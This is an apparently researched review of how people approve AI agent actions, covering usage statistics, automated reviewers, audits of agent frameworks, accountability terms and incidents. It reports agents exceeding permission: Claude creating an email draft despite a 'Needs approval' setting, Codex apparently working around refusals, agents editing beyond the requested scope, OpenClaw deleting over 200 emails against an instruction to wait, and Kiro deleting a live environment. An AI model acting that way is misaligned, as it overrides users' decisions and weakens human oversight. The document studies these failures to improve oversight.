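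Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is the best reason to suspect that people approve requests inattentively. At that rate, though, danger probably explains few of the refusals in ordinary use. If 1% of real requests were dangerous and users refused 13.6% of those, they would be refusing 0.14% of all requests because of danger. The other refusals, 2.9% of all requests, would have some other cause, such as a user disliking the agent's approach.

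OpenAI's figures give some support to the view that most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the company's internal use, its automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests to leave Codex's sandbox. A model doesn't get tired, so a very high approval rate need not come from fatigue. However, OpenAI measured the 99% against requests that its own staff had approved, so the figure may partly show that the model makes the same decisions as people who were clicking quickly.

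Anthropic sees the gap between prompts and plans as evidence that people examine plans more closely, but it could also arise because a plan contains many steps and an objection to any of them is a reason to send it back. If users objected to 3% of steps, independently of each other, they would reject 39% of sixteen-step plans without reading any step more carefully than they read a prompt. Users also lose less by rejecting a plan than by rejecting a prompt, and many rejections are probably requests for a better draft. The 39% rejection rate for plans does at least show that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes.

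### Actions that never reach a prompt

The 97% leaves out actions that people have already exempted from approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start other programs. If both percentages refer to all active users, as their total of 48% suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

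Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned approval prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no approvals.

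A user might write such a rule because she is tired of approving the same harmless script. If the agent later runs a different script under that rule, the log will record that she permitted it, even though she never judged it. Such rules also mean that users refuse a smaller share of actions than the 3% suggests. If rules let through half of the actions that would otherwise have caused a prompt, users would be refusing 1.5% of those actions.

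### Approving less and interrupting more

A more favourable explanation for why people stop approving individual actions is that they watch the work instead and step in when something goes wrong. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between a user's message and the point where Claude Code stops.

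Some of that increase would occur even if people paid no more attention than before. A user who approves each action can stop the work by refusing a prompt, but once she turns prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

The interruptions also don't seem to be mainly about permission. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and the researchers couldn't check the conversations by hand because of privacy rules.

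Watching an agent works best when a mistake develops slowly or someone can reverse it. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This also helps to explain high approval rates, since people lose little by approving actions they can undo. But a user watching an agent has no time to interrupt an email that takes a second to send.

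### How practitioners say they decide

Usage records show what people clicked but not why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners for their reasons. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to design a survey, which 115 people completed. The 107 who answered the questions about permission requests could choose several answers.

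| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked | 22.4% |
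| They approve by default | 20.6% |

The answers suggest that people give more attention to riskier requests. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to allow an action that only reads data, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Many would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). If practitioners behave this way, an overall approval rate could hide careful decisions about the few requests that matter. However, the poor performance of Anthropic's testers is a reason to doubt that practitioners are this careful.

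The survey also gives reasons to distrust self-reports. Although 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, fewer than half said they read requests carefully. Similarly, 73.0% of the full sample believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 62.6% had doubted whether agents really took the actions they reported. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

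Several interviewees described giving up on review when they were short of time. One developer, imagining a delivery due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. The survey has no separate figure for approvals under a deadline, and the closest is the 42.1% who sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

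Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters for systems that learn which actions to allow from past approvals. If someone approves forty requests during a rushed afternoon, such a system might infer that she is happy with those kinds of action and stop asking about them, even on days when she has time to look.

### Allowed but not intended

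Some interviewees gave an agent permission and then found that it did more than they wanted. In two cases, the agent did this without crossing a technical boundary. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

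In both cases the permission specified where the agent could work, and the instruction specified what it should do there. Software can easily limit which folders an agent may edit, but it can keep the agent to the task only by interpreting what the user meant. Dougherty holds that the scope of consent depends on the evidence for interpreting it. On that view, the instruction to change one project would count against reading the folder permission as consent to change the rest.

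A refusal can be just as hard to interpret. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while using it in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he felt that it had found a way around his refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents look for alternatives by design, so it may have found an acceptable route, but he could not tell. An ordinary "No" button doesn't distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password. The researchers suggest letting users choose between the two.

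### Constant prompts or hidden review

People's approval habits depend partly on the settings that products offer. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), Codex, and ChatGPT in its ordinary chat and agent modes. Using a fresh account for each product, they tried the available permission settings and checked whether the agent followed them. In general, users had to choose between answering frequent prompts and handing decisions to a model they could barely see or control.

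In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT could open Gmail without the approval it needed in chat mode.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. The browser's technical log marked the request as not requiring approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but anyone who later saw the setting would reasonably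 assume that a person had approved the draft. The user could prevent unapproved drafts only by blocking the tool.

Codex was more open about automated review, which it offered as a setting that was off by default. Once on, the setting applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not decide on emails herself and leave file edits to the automated reviewer. A user could not revoke Claude Cowork's permission to read or delete files in a folder, and an old session kept that permission if she reopened it.

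Researchers have proposed alternatives that let individual users set permissions. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 of these designs for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Many designs had one or two, but none had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products did.

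This review shows what the settings did in practice, which usage records and interviews don't show. It covers products from only two companies, and the researchers had to infer how the products made decisions because they could not inspect the code. The products have also changed since the review, especially Anthropic's.

### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced automated review as a preview that Team customers could switch on, and Anthropic explained how it worked on 25 March 2026. In early June, Anthropic (2026) made it available to people using Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. A new version had extended the default further by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the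 change. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the default now covers interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider, unless users or administrators choose otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, taking the change well beyond programmers.

Using OpenAI's internal figures, Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With the automated reviewer, a person therefore made three decisions instead of 720. Those three should receive more attention, but nobody has reported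 whether they do.

Anthropic supported its own change by comparing real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It examined the sessions from May to June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

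Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake can do more damage. However, auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give them more chances to go wrong.

The gap could also come entirely from which sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag all six in each mode, along with 89 harmless sessions in manual mode and 244 in auto mode, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions contain serious harm, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, or how many sessions each mode had in total. Serious unrequested harm did occur in sessions with manual approval, and in some of them the user may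 have clicked "Approve" on the harmful action itself.

### What is left for a person to decide

In auto mode, Claude Code still prompts the user about any action that the user or their organisation has marked "ask", and about tools that require a person's answer. It also prompts the user the first time it tries to read a file outside the project's folders. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts until the user approves an action.

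The user's other decisions now depend on what she writes in the conversation. If the reviewer blocks a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, she cannot clear the block by writing "you can force-push". She has to name the detail that makes the action dangerous, such as which branch it will overwrite. Her approval then covers only that one action unless she says it should last, so it is narrower and clearer than the permission most clicks give.

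A restriction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, even if Claude thinks a condition for lifting it has been met. The reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so it can miss the restriction if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action.

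Automated review also sometimes misjudges how far a person's consent extends. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what a user authorised, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised. One user had written "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic had tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

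## Audits of agent software, contracts and logs

An approval step gives a person control only if the software acts on her answer. Usage records count clicks but don't show whether refused actions stopped or approved ones went ahead. Researchers can test this by giving the software each answer in turn and checking what changes. They can also read the contracts and technical documents to learn what the records would later prove.

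### Testing both answers

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, hold agent software to two obligations. Refusal safety means that no refused action takes effect, even if the software later reverses it. Authorisation completeness means that every approved action goes ahead within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and any conditions on the approval still hold. The approved work still outstanding is

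*P*(*τ*) = *A*(*τ*) \ *done*(*τ*)

where *τ* is the run so far, *A*(*τ*) is the set of actions that the person's latest decision approves, and *done*(*τ*) is the set already completed. If she approves cancelling order A and refuses to cancel order B, the agent must cancel A and leave B alone.

For each task, the researchers ran the agent twice from the same customer records and proposed action, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". They then checked the records directly rather than relying on a model's judgement or the agent's own report. If an approved action was missing, they performed it on a copy of the records to confirm that it had been possible.

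Tests must include both approvals and refusals because a program that never acts would pass every refusal test. When Deng and colleagues tried such a program on 100 tasks, it passed all 100 refusal tests but completed none of the approved work. A program that always acts completed all the approved work but also carried out every refused action.

Three models did far better than either program. Each was tested on 100 retail tasks, such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. When the tasks were approved, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96. When the tasks were refused, none of the models carried them out. The models also obeyed refusals in 72 further runs in which the researchers added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline or an earlier approval that no longer applied. Because each model was tested on only 100 refused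 tasks, its true failure rate on refusals of this kind could still be as high as 3.7%.

Not all seven unfinished tasks were mistakes. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol found a price difference on an exchange and asked the customer to confirm, which seems right if she had not agreed to the new price. In another, it cancelled one of two approved items and then asked again about the second, although nothing had changed. Over 3,300 further approval runs, the models left 68 unfinished, or 2.1%. Restating exactly what the person had approved raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the improvement came from only three tasks, so it could be chance.

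### Approvals lost after the click

The framework, the software around the model, has to run the actions the model requests. Deng and colleagues tested several frameworks with fixed requests, so that any lost action would be due to the framework.

CrewAI, a popular framework, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. The failures occurred when a task had split into parallel branches or reached a branching point and then paused for approval. CrewAI recorded the approval and restored the saved data, but did not put the approved step back on its list of pending work. After the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions went ahead. The original version had stopped all 672 refused actions, so testing only refusals would not have revealed the fault. The runs repeated 42 proposals in many combinations, so the results do not imply that CrewAI users would lose half of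 their approvals.

Google's Agent Development Kit dropped one of two approvals when the application returned both in a single reply. The agent had proposed two cancellations at once, and the person had approved both, but only one ran. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. When the application returned the approvals separately, both cancellations ran. The approver would have made the same decision in either case, with no sign in her answer that one approval would be dropped.

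These faults are not inevitable. Two other frameworks, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost no approved actions in the comparable replays.

### A transfer whose condition had failed

People often approve an action on a condition. Suppose an account holds $1,000, and its owner approves a $400 transfer provided that at least $500 remains. If a separate $200 payment goes through first, the transfer would leave only $400, so it no longer has her approval.

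Deng and colleagues tested conditional approval with simulated bank accounts in a framework called Agno. A person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained, and another authorised payment reduced the balance before the agent resumed. Agno ran the transfer anyway in all four approved runs with each of the three models. It had stored the approval as permission for the transfer and did not check the condition again.

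Withdrawing an approval did not work reliably either. In a second test, the person sent a new message withdrawing her approval of one transfer and approving a different one. Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message, again in all four runs with each model. Her latest decision was in the conversation, but Agno acted on an older approval that it had stored separately.

### Workflows that ignored a refusal

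Many people build agents with little code, using tools such as n8n, which links online services into automated workflows. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues searched an archive of 5,606 public n8n workflows and selected 100 whose approval steps they could interpret. They replayed what happened after the approval step and intercepted outgoing requests so that no message or post reached anyone. Fifty-nine workflows allowed a fair comparison between approving and rejecting.

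A refusal stopped the action in 55 of these workflows, but the action went ahead in the other four. Three of the four never checked the answer, so they sent a customer reply, queued a video for production or published a social media post whichever button the person pressed. The fourth followed its separate path for rejections, but that path recorded the item's status as "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed the fault.

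An inspector who checked only for an approval step would have passed all four. They make up 6.8% of the comparable workflows (95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%), but the sample was not random, and the researchers do not present this as a rate for all of n8n. Some public workflows may also be demonstrations that nobody uses for real work.

### How a faulty gate misleads the log

Suppose the hospital's coordinator refuses to approve the mailing of 4,200 invitations and the software sends them anyway. Anyone who knows that mailings need approval and sees that the invitations went out will reasonably infer that the coordinator approved them. The coordinator can prove otherwise if the log kept the refusal. But if the software had the same fault as the fourth n8n workflow, the recorded status would support the mistaken inference.

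A lost approval can also mislead an investigator. An employee might approve a customer's cancellation, but the framework could lose the approval and the company could keep charging her. The employee would believe the matter was closed, while the customer would assume the company had ignored her. In the bank transfer example, a log might show a genuine approval followed by a payment that drew on the reserve. If the log omitted the account owner's condition, she would seem to have approved a payment she had ruled out.

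In each case, someone reading the log would attribute to the approver an outcome that came from the framework's code or the workflow's design. Deng and colleagues propose comparing four records in order: the person's decision, the actions the model requested, the actions the framework ran, and the resulting changes in the data. The first mismatch shows where to look for the fault. If the model never requested an approved action, the investigator should examine the model. If the model requested it but the framework didn't run it, the fault is in the framework. An action that ran after a refusal suggests that the workflow never used the answer. This method requires a log with all four records, but an entry such as "approved by coordinator, 14:02" contains only the decision.

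The audit shows that these faults exist and can be reproduced, but it cannot show how often they cause harm, because the researchers chose risky situations and ran them on copies of data. They also scripted every decision, so there was no real approver whose understanding they could measure.

### Responsibility in providers' terms

Even if the software correctly carries out every decision the approver makes, someone may later ask whether the approver checked the work. Providers' contracts usually make checking the user's job. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents, as of February 2026, from nine providers of AI programming tools. The providers generally let users own the output and hold them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, tells users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

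Many of the terms also limit what a user could recover if something went wrong. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid. Replit, an online programming platform, requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform. Treude notes that developers may see such terms only when they open an account, because the products rarely mention these duties while developers are working.

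Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. Under these terms, a developer has the same duty to check the result whether they accept one suggested line of code or let an agent change fifty files overnight. This duty was reasonable when people saw each suggestion before using it, but it becomes harder to meet as agents do more between human decisions. Treude suggests linking responsibility to specific events, such as starting a task, approving a plan, making a change and deploying it.

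These terms divide responsibility between the provider and its customer. The customer is often a company, so a contract that makes "you" responsible doesn't settle which employee had to do the checking. It also doesn't determine what either party owes outsiders, such as people whose data an agent leaked.

### Nine events and five questions

In *Where Accountability Lives* (August 2026, revised September 2026), Farrag and Saber took up Treude's suggestion. The study concerns pull requests, the usual way of changing software on platforms such as GitHub, where many teams store their code. A developer or an agent proposes a change, other people may review and approve it, and someone then merges it into the project.

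The researchers archived 121 documents, of which 107 were distinct. Of the 121, 89 were technical pages about four programming agents: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Another 14 described GitHub's own controls and related standards, and 18 were terms and other policy documents from seven providers. For nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the finished software, they asked five questions:

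- Authority: who may cause the event?
- Execution: who carried it out, and under whose name?
- Verification: who has to check, and does the software insist on it?
- Consequence: whom do the terms hold responsible?
- Record: what evidence of the event remains?

Farrag made the first classification alone. A second person, who had not seen his answers, then repeated 25 decisions about whether 13 safeguards force a check and who performs it. The two agreed on 23. Both disagreements concerned a rule that Copilot's agent cannot merge its own pull requests, which the second person could not find in the archive. The researchers had saved an error page by mistake, and they later retrieved the correct page, which contained the rule. This test covered only part of the study, and 44 of the 116 entries in the final map had a second reader.

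The contracts could hardly be compared with the technical documents on events, because none of the 18 policy documents uses a word for any of the nine events in its software sense. They use "assignment", for instance, only for transferring a contract or licence, never for giving an agent a task.

### A duty to check and no record of checking

GitHub's terms for individual users make them responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show a user had done this, for any of the four agents at any of the nine events. The records show that someone opened, approved or merged a pull request, but not that the person examined the change.

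GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented, or what they looked at. The entry disappears after 180 days. A developer who reads a change carefully and merges it without submitting a review leaves no evidence of having read it.

Farrag and Saber overstate their case when they conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed the change. GitHub must distinguish approvals from comments to count the approvals a project requires, and the pull request displays them. Their stronger point is that neither the log nor the pull request shows whether the approver understood the change, although this was already true when people reviewed other people's code.

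Even a mandatory approval step may be weak evidence that anyone reviewed the code. When Copilot's agent proposes a change, GitHub by default holds back automated workflows, such as tests, until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises reading the code first, but the button requires only the click, so a careful reviewer and one performing what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review would both complete the step. Project administrators have been able to remove this step since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

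The names in the record can also be misleading. Copilot's agent appears as the author of its changes, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts its replies to reviewers under the user's GitHub account, and only a label in the text marks them as the agent's. It normally adds a note to each saved change crediting the model, but the user can turn that off. An investigator who relied on account names alone would attribute similar work to the agent in one project and to a person in another.

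### Different rules at the merge

Merging is often the last point at which someone can stop a faulty change from entering the project. Farrag and Saber found that in August 2026 the four agents' documents described quite different rules for merging.

| Agent | Documented rule | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | It cannot approve or merge its own pull requests | A person |
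| Claude Code, in auto mode | It may not merge a pull request that no human has approved, unless a person permits a retry | A person |
| Claude Code, outside auto mode | Anthropic advises users to review changes before merging | Nobody |
| Cursor | A product can approve pull requests up to a risk level that a person set | Software |
| Devin | Its maker recommends human review, but the interface offers automatic merging | Nobody |

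GitHub's rule for its agent comes closest to keeping the decision with a second person. GitHub requires a human to review and merge the agent's draft pull requests. If a project requires approvals, the person who gave the agent the task cannot supply one. However, GitHub also has an app that lets users tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the project's rules allow.

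Most safeguards depend on how a team has set up its project. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that hold work back until a check takes place. Providers document ways to switch 13 of them on or off, or to bypass them. Providers stated the default setting for only six of the 15, and the researchers inferred the other nine. A team that has read the documents may therefore still need to look at its own settings to know which checks it has.

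### Approvals that software records

Cursor's product goes further than automated review of an agent's next step, because it evaluates a finished change and enters an approval where a colleague would. Farrag and Saber studied Cursor under its old name. It has been called Grok Build since the end of November 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a product that gives each pull request a risk rating and approves those that meet the team's criteria and do not exceed the team's maximum risk level. The product can also use findings from Cursor's other review agents, and it refuses approval if they report a problem that needs a human. If one of those agents has started a check, the product waits about eight minutes and does not approve if the check is still unfinished. If an agent never started its check, the product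 decides without it. Cursor warns that the product "does not replace a full code review".

A person contributes to such an approval by setting a standing rule before the change exists. This contribution may be small, because a team that writes no instructions gets Cursor's default criteria. On Cursor's Team plans, every member can edit the product's settings, so a developer could raise the maximum risk level and then submit a change that qualifies for approval only under the new setting. Cursor guards against a similar trick with policy files, which contain a project's approval rules. If a pull request alters one of these files, the product uses the older version or requires a human.

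Cursor's *Terms of Service* nevertheless make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Another clause makes users solely responsible for the effects of a feature that runs code without manual review, but it does not mention approving pull requests. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction here, since people can delegate a check and remain responsible for it. But on their reading of the documents, the approval record is the same whether a person or the software made the judgement, so it does not show which one did. GitHub's log has a field that marks some events as an agent's, but they found no documentation on whether it would mark an approval from Cursor's shared service account.

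Cursor is no longer unusual in this. On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewer could submit approvals that count towards a project's required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators choose which files it covers. If someone adds new code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, as a person's would. The announcement does not say whether Copilot may approve work by its own coding agent. If it may, one person could assign a task to Copilot, let Copilot's reviewer supply the required approval and merge the result without involving anyone else.

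Smaller companies sell similar products. cubic's *auto approval* describes a "shadow" setting that shows what the product would have approved, and a "live" setting that submits real approvals on GitHub. One of cubic's policies approves every change in which its reviewer finds no problems. Greptile's *auto approve prs* describes a product that approves a change only if it gets a perfect score from Greptile's reviewer and stays within a risk limit that the user sets.

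A team that requires one approval for each change may meet the requirement without anyone reading the code. Allowing this could be sensible for corrections to documentation, and the person who adopted the policy could answer for it. But the number of approved pull requests would no longer show how many a person had approved.

### How far to trust a missing record

It is hard to prove from documents that something does not exist, because one overlooked page can refute the claim. Farrag and Saber made eight claims that an agent's documents did not describe some rule or record. When people who had not made the claims retested them, five were wrong. Saber read each provider's full set of pages and refuted four, using two pages that Farrag had not cited, one of which described auto mode's block on merging unapproved pull requests. A later check refuted a fifth, about Cursor, and one of the three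 surviving claims needed a qualification.

The finding that no record shows the user's check is also a claim of absence, separate from the eight, and Farrag and Saber advise readers to keep in mind how poorly those eight held up. A counterexample at any of the 36 combinations of agent and event would refute the finding, but both researchers read the agents' full page sets and found none. The closest match was a GitHub feature for sorting reported problems, which records a reason for each change it makes. GitHub limits that feature to details such as who should handle a problem, so it does not record reasons for approving code. A provider might also keep a suitable record without documenting it.

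Published documents can't show what people do at these events or whether a missing record has ever hurt anyone, so Farrag and Saber also cite research on real projects. Peralta and colleagues examined 717 pull requests written by agents and reviewed by people. Of the merged ones, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Of the rejected ones, 33.1% had no observable reason for the rejection. A developer can read a change closely without commenting, however, so these figures don't measure how many merged changes went unread.

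## Incident reports

Incident reports start from a harm and trace it back to the approval, if there was one. Most of the evidence comes from leaked records, company statements or the person affected, so the reports often show what the software did more clearly than what the approver saw.

### Cigna's batches of denials

The best-documented case predates AI agents. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. The software pays claims that match the list. Any other claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, whose signature makes it a denial on medical grounds. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on those grounds.

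Cigna doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to internal documents and former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in two months. At one minute each, these would have taken about 2,000 hours, or two months of full-time work by six doctors.

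Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of Dopke's letters, in which Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test as not "medically necessary". The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

The letter presented the denial as Dopke's medical judgement. If the reporting is right, the people who wrote the list had already made most of that judgement. In 2014, for example, Cigna added a nerve test to the list after a company presentation estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Whoever approved that policy could have explained it, but a patient's letter named only the doctor who signed.

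Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July 2023 press release, the company described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures (Cigna, 2023). On its PxDx fact page, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician individually reviews the unmatched claims, no more than 50 at a time.

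The criticism concerns the claims that software did not pay, so the 94% figure does not answer it. A limit of 50 is consistent with both Cigna's account and the former doctor's, and does not settle how long a doctor spent on each claim. Appeals would have exposed few mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to challenge a PxDx denial.

In May 2023, a congressional committee asked Cigna for documents, ProPublica reported, and in July patients sued the company in California. Their health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the system. Federal judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Courthouse News, he found that the plan did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes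 the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

The patients lost other parts of the case. Drozd dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the six named plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, after Cigna submitted sworn evidence that the system had not denied their insurance claims. Patients may therefore not have been able to tell from a denial whether PxDx had produced it. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

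Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides proposed a new timetable in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposal, the patients would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent a wider group. The existing schedule set a trial for 30 November 2027. The parties were sharing evidence with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) lists as filed in November 2023.

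### An instruction to wait that nothing enforced

Summer Yue directs alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but in her much larger real inbox it deleted more than 200 messages. Her posts included screenshots of her ordering it to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

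Nobody approved these deletions. Yue had the right to decide what happened to her inbox, and her instruction was clear. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during "compaction", the shortening of a long conversation. Compaction can drop an instruction, as it can in Claude Code's auto mode. Losing the instruction this way would explain why weeks of success with a small inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle a large one.

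"Confirm before acting" is text that the model reads along with everything else in the conversation. It works only if the model asks before each deletion. If compaction removes the text, or the model gives it too little weight, the email software receives an ordinary delete request and carries it out.

A gate is an approval step that software outside the model enforces. Its rule is stored separately from the conversation, so it still applies if it is lost from the model's context. Yan, who begins with Yue's case, built such a gate between an agent and its tools.

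A gate must still identify which requests delete something. Yan's software used a model to label each tool from its name, description and inputs. On 100 tools not used in its design, the main label agreed with human reviewers' labels 90% of the time. The gate prompted the user when a label was uncertain, but a wrong label given with high confidence could let a deletion through. Even when a request is labelled correctly, the software must follow the user's answer, and Deng and colleagues found workflows that acted after a refusal. Yue wanted only suggestions, so the safest arrangement would have been to let the agent read her email but not delete anything.

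Yue took the blame, calling it a "rookie mistake" to move from the test inbox to the real one. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, raised the case at a trade conference. Crawford criticized companies for "accountability laundering", their habit of blaming an algorithm, and called for audits that trace what went wrong from end to end. Yue's admission leaves open whether OpenClaw's developers should have required approval for deletions by default.

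### Amazon's December outage

On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, had let the company's Kiro coding agent change a live system in December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to four unnamed people. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. They also said the engineers had made the changes without a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

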